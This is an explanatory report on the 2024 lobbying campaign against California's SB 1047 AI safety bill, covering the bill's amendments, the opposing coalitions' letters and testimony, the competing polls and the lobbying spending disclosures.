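# Tech trade associations' lobbying against California's SB 1047

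## The bill and the associations that opposed it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature passed it in the last days of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. From March onwards, several trade associations, which member companies fund to speak for them to lawmakers and the public, worked to stop the bill. They sent letters, testified, used a poll and advertising, and finally appealed to Newsom himself.

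Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, sponsoring a bill means promoting it from outside the legislature alongside its author. The bill's best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted both men.

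### What the bill would have required

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most of its duties on developers of "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed then.

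The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It included other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

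Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to shut it down. The shutdown duty covered only the training run and the copies and derivatives the developer controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its precautions, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol with redactions and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

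Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it would have to give the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

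The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that run large computing clusters, mostly cloud providers. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep those records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Both opponents and supporters called this a know-your-customer duty, after similar rules for banks.

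The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for damages, an injunction or a civil penalty. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, the caps were about $10 million and $30 million. The civil penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines for cluster operators were capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one. The bill also protected employees who reported safety problems, and it set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though only if a later budget paid for it.

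### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill. The differences matter in judging the campaign because an objection that was fair in March could be out of date by September. The table shows the versions in which the main terms changed. Its entries are based on the two committees' analyses, the final text and the official digests that CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces.

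| Version | Models covered | Certification | Standard for developers | Maximum penalty | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 March | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Positive safety determination before training, under penalty of perjury (renamed "limited duty exemption" on 16 April) | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
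| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Limited duty exemption, or a yearly certification under penalty of perjury | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability | As in March | As in March |
| 20 June | As on 5 June, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No exemption; all developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | "Reasonable assurance" of no unreasonable risk of critical harm | As in March | The Division, now in the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board |
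| 19 and 22 August (passed 28 and 29 August) | As on 20 June, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | Signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General, without the perjury clause | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only with harm or imminent threat | No Division; the agency updates thresholds with approval from a nine-member board |
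| 29 September | Newsom vetoed the bill | – | – | – | – |

The certification duty changed most. The March version of the bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and exempted a developer that could do so from most of the other obligations. The Assembly privacy committee, quoting the California Chamber of Commerce, thought it made little sense to require a judgement about a model that did not yet exist. Opponents would not have chosen the committee's remedy, which abolished the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks, and made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

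The 19 August version went further in the industry's direction. It removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and narrowed the ban on release from models that "can cause or enable" a critical harm to models that "will cause or materially enable" one. Not every change was a concession. The same version brought the audits forward from 2028 to 2026. The March text, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, let the Attorney General obtain an injunction only in response to harm or imminent danger. The final text applied that condition to the penalty but not to injunctions.

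The bill passed by large majorities, though they shrank over time. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records a Senate vote of 32 to 1 on 21 May, followed by Assembly committee votes of 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. An encyclopedia entry with the same title gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

### The associations

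The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is the state's general business lobby, with members from every industry, most of which will never train an AI model. CalChamber led the largest coalition against the bill, and its policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed the coalition's letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March and to Newsom in September.

TechNet is a national association of technology companies with a strong presence in state capitals. Dylan Hoffman represented it on the March letter. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an older technology association based in Washington, and Naomi Padron represented it. Both associations worked within CalChamber's coalition from the beginning.

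Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a centre-left technology group, opposed the bill separately. Its founder and chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, previously worked at Google. He and his colleague Todd O'Boyle spoke for the group on SB 1047.

NetChoice, another Washington association, represents online businesses and is best known for suing states over their internet laws. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group represents Bay Area employers in technology and other industries.

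Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that Google, Apple and Amazon were among the funders of Chamber of Progress, and that CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress together represent many of Silicon Valley's biggest firms. This describes the groups in September 2025, a year after the veto, so it is good evidence of the kind of company they answer to but weaker evidence of who funded them in 2024.

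An association's signature does not show what each member thought. The big developers also took positions under their own names. According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote to Newsom after the August amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### Two coalitions

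CalChamber's coalition began with eight organisations. Its letter of 26 March, which CCIA (2024) published, named CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, the Software and Information Industry Association, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Association of National Advertisers and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. Only three of the eight are technology associations in the ordinary sense.

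By 6 September, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, there were fourteen. Six of the original eight remained. The newcomers were:

- the Los Angeles Area and San Diego Regional chambers of commerce
- the California Land Title Association
- the California branch of the National Association of Women Business Owners
- the National Venture Capital Association
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group
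- Tech San Diego
- the Technology Councils of North America

The manufacturers' association and the Software and Information Industry Association were no longer among the signatories. Their absence is weak evidence that they had changed position. Both were still on the Assembly committee's list of opponents in June, and an organisation can miss a letter because internal approval is slow.

The other coalition was smaller and more ideological. Its letter to Newsom, on the website of NetChoice (2024), is dated only "August 2024", but it discusses powers that the 19 August version of the bill gave the Government Operations Agency, so it must come from the second half of the month. The eight signatories were Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council, Engine, Context Fund, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Not all of them were trade associations.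 R Street and TechFreedom are think tanks that favour light regulation, and Engine is a non-profit that lobbies for startups. The signatories stressed that they came from across the ideological spectrum.

The two veto letters together represent 21 organisations, and only the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both. TechNet and CCIA did not sign the second letter, and Chamber of Progress and NetChoice did not sign CalChamber's, although all four asked for a veto within a few weeks of each other.

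### Counting the opponents

The letters account for a small part of the recorded opposition. By the end of the session, more than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis tally reported by Pluribus News.

In the spring, supporters had outnumbered opponents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis in April listed 41 supporters and nine opponents. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents, not counting two groups on each side that wanted amendments first. If the number of opponents later passed 150 and they outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, there were probably still around fifty supporters. Almost all of the growth was among opponents, and most of it came after the middle of June.

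The tally is good evidence of a successful effort to mobilise opponents, but poor evidence of how many people or companies objected to the bill, because it gives every entry the same weight. CalChamber and a single startup each count once. A large technology company can appear under its own name and again through each association it belongs to. The total also mixes AI companies and business groups with venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

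Some organizations on the June list had no obvious stake in frontier AI, including the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, the Flasher Barricade Association, and two companies that handle insurance claims and managed care. It seems unlikely that any of them would train a model using 10^26 operations. They may have worried about how the bill would affect the AI tools they buy, but it seems at least as likely that they joined because CalChamber recruited them.

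Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, explained the late surge differently. He told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies. Klein was a partisan, but his account fits the timing. The list of supporters calls for the same caution, since many were small AI safety groups and young startups, and a few dozen of those do not amount to a public movement either.

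## The letters and testimony to legislators

The associations made their case against the bill's design in four documents. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March. CalChamber's coalition wrote to the same committee on 26 March, in the letter CCIA published. It wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May, in a letter the software association SIIA (2024) published. On 23 August, the day after the last amendments, the coalition sent the whole Assembly a floor alert, a short notice urging members to vote no.

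The letters and testimony raise seven objections to the bill's design. Some were correct about the bill's wording at the time, and amendments later addressed them. Others were based on a misreading of the bill from the start, or were still being made after the wording they criticized had changed.

### Certifying safety before training

In March the bill provided for a "positive safety determination", a developer's certified finding that a model would not have a hazardous capability. CalChamber argued that developers have to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had made the determination. It said the bill therefore put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models altogether. Chamber of Progress, writing about the version before the 20 March amendments, called the determination "effectively impossible" and suggested that halting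 development was the bill's "transparent aim".

This was not a fatal flaw, because the determination was an exemption rather than a permit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the finding, and expected that most could not. Those developers could still train their models once they had met the bill's other duties, such as security, a means of shutdown and a safety protocol. They would then test the trained model, and even if it did not pass, they could release it with reasonable safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk remained.

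The March text did bar training in some cases, which CalChamber overlooked. A developer could not begin training a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This rule also required a judgement about a model that did not yet exist, and CalChamber's catch-22 argument would have been stronger if directed at it.

By May, the coalition had dropped the catch-22 paragraph from its letter. The bill now called the determination a "limited duty exemption". The coalition dismissed this as "a distinction without a difference", because a developer that did not qualify had the same duties as one that had failed to make the old determination. This argument was largely correct, but it conceded the committee's point that the bill had always allowed developers to train without the determination. The coalition still opened its letter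 by telling senators that the bill required a positive safety determination before training.

### Answering for what others do

CalChamber objected that a developer who trained a model without any data on biological weapons would be held responsible for the result if someone else fine-tuned the released model on that data. The March text of the bill gave grounds for this concern, since it counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

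In August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* compared the bill to a law requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody could ever use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. If somebody did, the designer would be automatically liable.

By August this was wrong on both counts, because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties. A closer comparison would be an engine maker that has to test for a foreseeable disaster and take sensible precautions against it. CalChamber also told members that developers would be liable for "any" harm from a model built on theirs. But a company that put enough computing power and more than $10 million into fine-tuning a covered model would have become responsible for it as a developer.

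The $10 million threshold does not address the weapons example, because fine-tuning a model on a small set of dangerous data could cost far less. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of such misuse. This was a better argument than the one about the engine, because nobody knew how a court would apply reasonable care to such a case. But the bill prohibited release only when the risk was unreasonable, which implies some risk was acceptable.

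Wiener answered the liability objection at an Assembly privacy committee hearing on 18 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He had refused requests for strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it acted reasonably, and for a private right to sue. He called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower" than existing liability because people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law without showing $500 million in damage.

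Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. The bill would therefore have added a narrow liability to a broad one, so developers had reason to think their liability would increase. Wiener also overstated the bill's protections when he said that a developer that had done the safety evaluation was protected. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had done the evaluation.

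### Shutdown, reporting and open release

Some developers release their models openly by publishing the weights (the numbers that training produces), so that anyone can run or modify the model. CalChamber argued in March that the shutdown duty would impede open release, and it was right. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the duty as covering all copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices", and a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

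By June the bill's shutdown requirement covered only models that a developer controlled. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that open-source developers had asked for this limit. The committee assured them in its analysis that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Ronak Daylami, testifying for CalChamber, accepted that the amendments had clarified the scope, but objected that a developer might still have to shut down harmless products built on its model.

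CalChamber's argument about safety incidents was weaker. It said the reporting duty was incompatible with open release because developers would have to monitor every downstream use. But as CalChamber itself explained in the same paragraph, the duty began only when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts pointing to one. That wording did not require developers to search for incidents.

Its other complaint, that the bill did not define "unsafe" behaviour, was fair. The June text dropped the word and counted only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. CalChamber did not raise incident reporting in the floor alert.

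The remaining open-source objection concerned liability. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to judge before release what others might do with them, and for some models the careful decision might have been not to publish. That would be a real loss for open research, but the bill was meant to require this kind of caution, and it applied only to the largest models.

### Perjury and prison

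Until August, the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so CalChamber was accurate when it warned of "potentially criminal liability". Chamber of Progress went further on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, noting that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California and warning that developers who failed to imagine every harmful use of their models could face the charge.

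The sentence was real, but the warning was misleading because perjury means swearing to something one knows to be false. A developer who overlooked a danger would have made a mistake rather than lied. The March text also treated a good-faith error as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

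Even so, it was awkward to ask executives to swear to predictions about systems their own engineers did not fully understand. Thomas Umberg, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, saw a tension between the good-faith clause and another that did not protect "unreasonable" determinations. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported, and CalChamber acknowledged the change in its floor alert.

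### The size threshold

CalChamber argued that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated a model's size with its risk. It said the bill would impose costs on responsible developers of large models but would not cover small models built for malicious purposes. It also predicted that the bill's size threshold would be obsolete within a year.

In a statement the Senate committee quoted, Wiener replied that computing power predicts a model's average performance fairly well. He added that without testing, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. The threshold determined which developers had to check for such capabilities, without labeling their models dangerous.

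The objection has some merit, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. But concern about small models is a reason to extend the bill to cover them, and CalChamber did not propose that in either letter or in the floor alert.

The March text had a second test, which also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. CalChamber called this test uncertain, and the committee agreed that it lacked clarity, asking who would choose the benchmarks. By June the bill no longer included the test. In August CalChamber complained that the bill relied on computing power and cost "rather than capability", although the deleted test had been the part of the definition based on capability.

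Umberg suggested letting the new regulator update the threshold, and the June amendments allowed that from 2027. Daylami then objected to the regulator's "expanded authority to change the threshold".

### Checks on cloud customers

The know-your-customer duty would have required cloud companies to record customers' card or account numbers and the internet address and time of each access. In March, CalChamber called this intrusive and asked whether the owner of the machines, of the software, or of the rented portion "operates" a cluster. In August, it added that the duty would violate customers' privacy and drive them away from American providers.

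But once the bill had a cost threshold, the duty applied only to customers using more than $100 million of computing power. Hardly any private individuals buy that much, and privacy is a weak reason for not asking such large corporate customers who they are. The coalition's own May letter also weakened the privacy argument, since it noted that a federal order already called for know-your-customer rules and complained that California's would be different.

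Amendments left most of this duty unchanged. The March text required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and the amendments changed "deploy" to "train". CalChamber still quoted the "deploy" wording in August, about two months after the Assembly committee had described the duty as applying to training.

### Startups and incumbents

Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies because it treated "derivative" models, which are built on existing models, more leniently than new ones. Its lawyer Jess Miers made this argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April, as transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). When Umberg asked how the bill favoured big companies, Miers answered that a derivative model was one already on the market, while a non-derivative model came from a new entrant.

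This confused new models with new companies. Google's next large model would have been non-derivative, like a startup's, and subject to the same duties. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model, as many do, would have benefited from the lighter treatment.

Miers made a stronger argument that, because computing power gets cheaper, a threshold only the largest companies could reach in 2024 might cover small companies a few years later. Umberg called this "a legitimate concern" and asked for "language, not a concept" to fix it. Wiener rejected the premise and would not promise amendments based on it. But the $100 million minimum added to the bill by June dealt with the problem, because the bill would no longer cover a model once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million.

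Compliance costs could still have been a greater burden for a small company. In June, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill, estimated that such testing took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. That is a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. The estimate excludes audits and legal advice, but testing costs of that size seem unlikely to have kept out a company that could afford the training.

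Wiener's sharpest reply was that big companies tended to be the ones saying the bill favoured big companies. Chamber of Progress's members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber. An argument can be right whoever pays for it, but companies that expect a law to protect them from competition do not usually fund a campaign against it.

In August, CalChamber made a different argument about startups, saying they would lose the chance to build on the latest large models. A representative of a San Diego weather-forecasting company had made a similar argument to the Assembly committee in June, while admitting that the bill would not cover the company's own model. This argument at least fits the large developers' interests, since it treats a burden on them as a burden on their customers. But it depends on the bill's duties being heavy enough to keep developers from releasing large models.

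### How legislators responded

Each side could call two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Daylami testified at both hearings, while TechNet and CCIA only stated their opposition. In April, Umberg said the committee had received just two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls".

Legislators themselves asked some of the hardest questions. Senator Dave Min doubted that California could hire people with enough expertise to regulate AI, and feared that the lobbyists opposing the bill might later use a weak state law to argue against a federal one. Umberg worried that a company 1% at fault might have to pay all the damages if the main culprit was overseas.

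This scrutiny did not always help the industry. Umberg pointed out that the bill did not provide for punitive damages and would need to include them if Wiener wanted them. They had been added by 30 April, and CalChamber complained in its next letter that the penalties had become harsher.

In June, Bauer-Kahan asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which she considered stricter, objected to risk assessments in California. CalChamber's members had only just received the bill's amendments, and Daylami said the group had not had time to compare the two measures. CalChamber had heard that the bill went further in some respects, but had no example to give.

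Wiener won every committee vote despite this opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's vote stood at 8 to 0 when the hearing moved on, though Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, said he could neither support the bill nor oppose it yet. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that Senate Appropriations approved it 5 to 0 on 16 May, eight days after the coalition's second letter. The Assembly privacy committee voted 8 to 0, but all three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Bauer-Kahan left the liability question to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill on 2 July with one vote against. The full Assembly voted on 28 August, five days after the floor alert. FastDemocracy records that 15 members did not vote, almost as many as voted no.

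### From March to August

By August, CalChamber had dropped its objections to incident reporting and to the Frontier Model Division, which was no longer in the bill, and had acknowledged the amendments on perjury and the timing of training. It still objected to the provisions on liability, the size threshold and cloud customers. It also added an objection that "critical harms" could include automated phishing campaigns, though the definition covered such a campaign only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. In June, Bauer-Kahan had said that nobody had complained to her directly about the definition.

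The concessions did not soften the coalition's position. In April Daylami was "respectfully in opposition" and said CalChamber's main concerns were about "workability". In June Daylami called the latest amendments the most substantial so far but declared "strong opposition". According to the floor alert sent to members, "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

The associations' opposition did not narrow as the bill's text improved, partly because the June amendments also added burdens, such as compulsory audits. A lobby also has little reason to sound satisfied just before a vote. But if workability had been the main concern, the opposition should still have narrowed. More likely, the associations objected above all to regulating the developers of models instead of the people who misuse them, as both CalChamber and Chamber of Progress had said in March. Legislators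 could not have met that objection without abandoning the bill.

CalChamber described the developer's duty in stricter terms after the bill had relaxed it. In its March and May letters, CalChamber warned that developers would be liable for failing to "foresee and block" harmful uses of their models. By the time of the floor alert, the bill required only "reasonable care", but CalChamber wrote in the matching sentence that developers would be liable for failing to "guarantee against" such uses.

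## The opinion poll, the advertising and the lobbying reports

CalChamber also tried to show legislators that voters agreed with it. Just before the final votes in August, it publicised a Bold Decision poll of 1,005 likely voters, conducted online from 9 to 12 August. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported that 46% opposed the bill, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral.

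### CalChamber's question

Before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought rules like these could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. They were then asked whether, given all this, they supported or opposed such a proposal.

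The question did not mention the bill's purpose, safety testing, catastrophic harm or the fact that the bill covered only very expensive models, and it included no argument from supporters.

The statement about a new agency was roughly right when Bold Decision asked the question, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, although developers did not need its permission to train a model. The August amendments had removed the Division by the time CalChamber publicised the result.

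The statement about fines was misleading on both dates. CalChamber itself had written in its March letter that the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million. A fine in the "tens of millions" was therefore possible only for a repeat offender or for a first offender whose model had cost at least $200 million. A startup that had spent $5 million training its own model would have owed nothing, because the bill did not cover that model.

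Fine-tuning a covered model could also bring a company under the bill, but only if it used almost a third of the computing power that defined a covered model, an amount few small startups could have afforded.

The August amendments made such a fine even less likely by counting only computing costs and requiring harm or an imminent threat. In both versions, the fine was for breaking duties in the bill itself, not for disobeying officials.

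The statement about companies leaving was hard to call false because it was presented as the opinion of "some". But The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. A company that moved its headquarters out of state would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its California business. Several unnamed researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus, the magazine reported.

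Denise Davis, speaking for CalChamber, told the magazine that the poll question came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the text on penalties. This fairly defends the claim that the bill allowed large fines, but it does not explain why the question said that small startups would pay them, or that the offence was ignoring bureaucrats' orders.

Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, noted that even this wording had not led a majority to oppose the bill. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that only 46% opposed it. Wiener and Olle had an obvious interest in discrediting the poll, and the strategist was anonymous, but the published wording supports their criticism.

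CalChamber put the full questions online only after the result had appeared in Politico's California newsletter, according to The American Prospect. Rosenblatt also went beyond the data by writing that voters had "great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs. The pollsters told respondents that other people had that concern, but none of the five questions in the memo asked whether respondents had it themselves.

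### The other polls

The bill's supporters also used slanted questions. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another of the sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. The survey described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The description mentioned no costs, new regulator or opposing argument, and 77% of respondents supported the proposal. The question was much closer to the actual bill than CalChamber's, but little better as a test of how people would react to a real debate.

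The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation and polls the public about it, ran at least four surveys on the bill. Its July survey, whose questions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), presented both sides' arguments unevenly. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents warned of red tape and harm to small developers but also accused supporters of "fear mongering", an insult that represents the opponents' case poorly. AIPI also told respondents that developers would be liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to object to.

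AIPI's *Poll* of early August was an explicit attempt to stop legislators from weakening the bill. It presented its findings as a rejection of amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. It also reported that 56% of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, which the legislature removed two weeks later.

AIPI then agreed the wording of a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* shows that the question listed the bill's main requirements, including audits and a new state board. The question then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument about dangerous uses. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

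| Commissioned or run by | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bill's sponsors | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | A favourable description only | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | The bill before the August amendments | 65% | 25% |
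| CalChamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | An unfavourable description only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August | – | Arguments from both sides | 70% | – |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Arguments from both sides, in agreed wording | 62% | 25% |

The gap between 65% and 28% must come mostly from the wording, since public opinion did not collapse between 5 and 9 August. This suggests that many respondents were forming a view of the bill as they read about it. CalChamber's pollsters asked how much people had heard about AI, but their memo lists no question about whether people had heard of SB 1047.

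The September poll is the best of the set because an opponent of the bill had agreed to the question. However, the question put the supporters' argument last, and the opposing argument left out the costs and lost jobs that CalChamber emphasised. On the other hand, the question overstated the board's role by describing it as regulating AI models.

The lead also shrank when AIPI gave respondents more to consider. Supporters were ahead by 54% to 28% when respondents were given a longer set of arguments, and by 48% to 33% when they were told which prominent people and groups were on each side.

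CalChamber's poll also found that 51% thought the federal government was the best place to set policy on safe AI, against 25% for the states. In AIPI's September poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law when there is no federal one.

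The polls suggest that most Californians liked the bill when they heard a reasonably fair description of it, but they do not show that people cared much about it. In July, 38% of respondents were unsure how their legislators should vote, and 47% said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. CalChamber's poll shows that a story about startups and bureaucrats could turn many people against the bill, but it is not evidence that voters opposed it.

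### What the spending reports disclose

It is even harder to tell how much the associations spent on this campaign. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. The *Lobbying Manual* (2019) from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that oversees lobbying disclosure, tells them to list the bills they "actively lobbied". An organisation has actively lobbied a bill if its staff or hired lobbyists contacted officials about it or had instructions to do so. Each report gives a total for the quarter but does not divide it among the bills.

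Payments to outside firms are a little more visible. Under the rules in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying* (2016), a company or association must name any firm it paid $2,500 or more in a quarter for services such as advertising or polling. It must also give the amount and a code for the main purpose, but it does not have to say which bill the advertisement or poll was about.

The exception is a group that works on only one bill. CalMatters (2026) could report that the Alliance for Legal Fairness spent over $234,000 in two quarters on a single privacy bill, because the group existed only to change that area of law. None of the associations that fought SB 1047 was set up for such a narrow purpose.

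California Target Book's *SB 1327*, a page on a 2024 journalism-funding bill, reproduces many of the lobbying filings. For July to September 2024, Chamber of Progress listed SB 1047 among 30 bills, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among 36 and CCIA among 25. The spending figures below come from the same page, from KQED (2024) for CalChamber and from CalMatters (2025) for CCIA.

| Association | Period in 2024 | Reported spending | Bills covered |
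| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CalChamber | January–March | Just under $1.2 million in total | More than 100 |
| CCIA | Whole year | Nearly $7.4 million in total, of which $7 million came from Google | 25 in July–September alone |
| Chamber of Progress | April–June | $15,000 to an outside lobbying firm | 10 |
| Chamber of Progress | July–September | $45,000 to the same firm | 10 |

Dividing these sums equally among the bills would give false precision, since an association might spend most of its money on two or three. Chamber of Progress's payments could have increased because of a busier campaign against SB 1047, or just as easily because of any other end-of-session fight. The firm's ten bills included two on paying news publishers and one on children's use of social media.

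CalChamber's spending raises the same difficulty, because its total for that summer would have covered work on both SB 1047 and SB 1327. In a review of the session, CalChamber (2024) called SB 1327 a "job killer" that had failed and named SB 1047 among the bills it wanted Newsom to veto.

### Google's $10.7 million

The largest sum that journalists have linked to SB 1047, Google's $10.7 million in reported lobbying expenses for July to September 2024, went mostly towards opposing other bills. It was about 41 times Google's average for the previous two quarters. CalMatters (2024) found that $7 million of this went to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran television and social media advertisements against AB 886 and SB 1327, two bills that would have made large platforms pay towards journalism.

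According to CalMatters's (2024) review of that quarter's filings, the two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting, almost exactly what Google had given them. The taxpayers' association did not list SB 1047 among the bills it lobbied on. CCIA did, but there is no sign that any of its advertising concerned the bill.

Google's total includes about $950,000 besides the payments to the two associations. That money paid for lobbying on more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies. Some of it probably went towards opposing SB 1047, but even all of it would be less than a tenth of the headline figure.

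Google also had a strong financial reason to concentrate on the journalism bills. Steve Glazer, the senator behind SB 1327, estimated it would raise $500 million a year from the major platforms. SB 1047 would have imposed testing and legal costs on Google for its largest models, but nothing like an annual charge on that scale.

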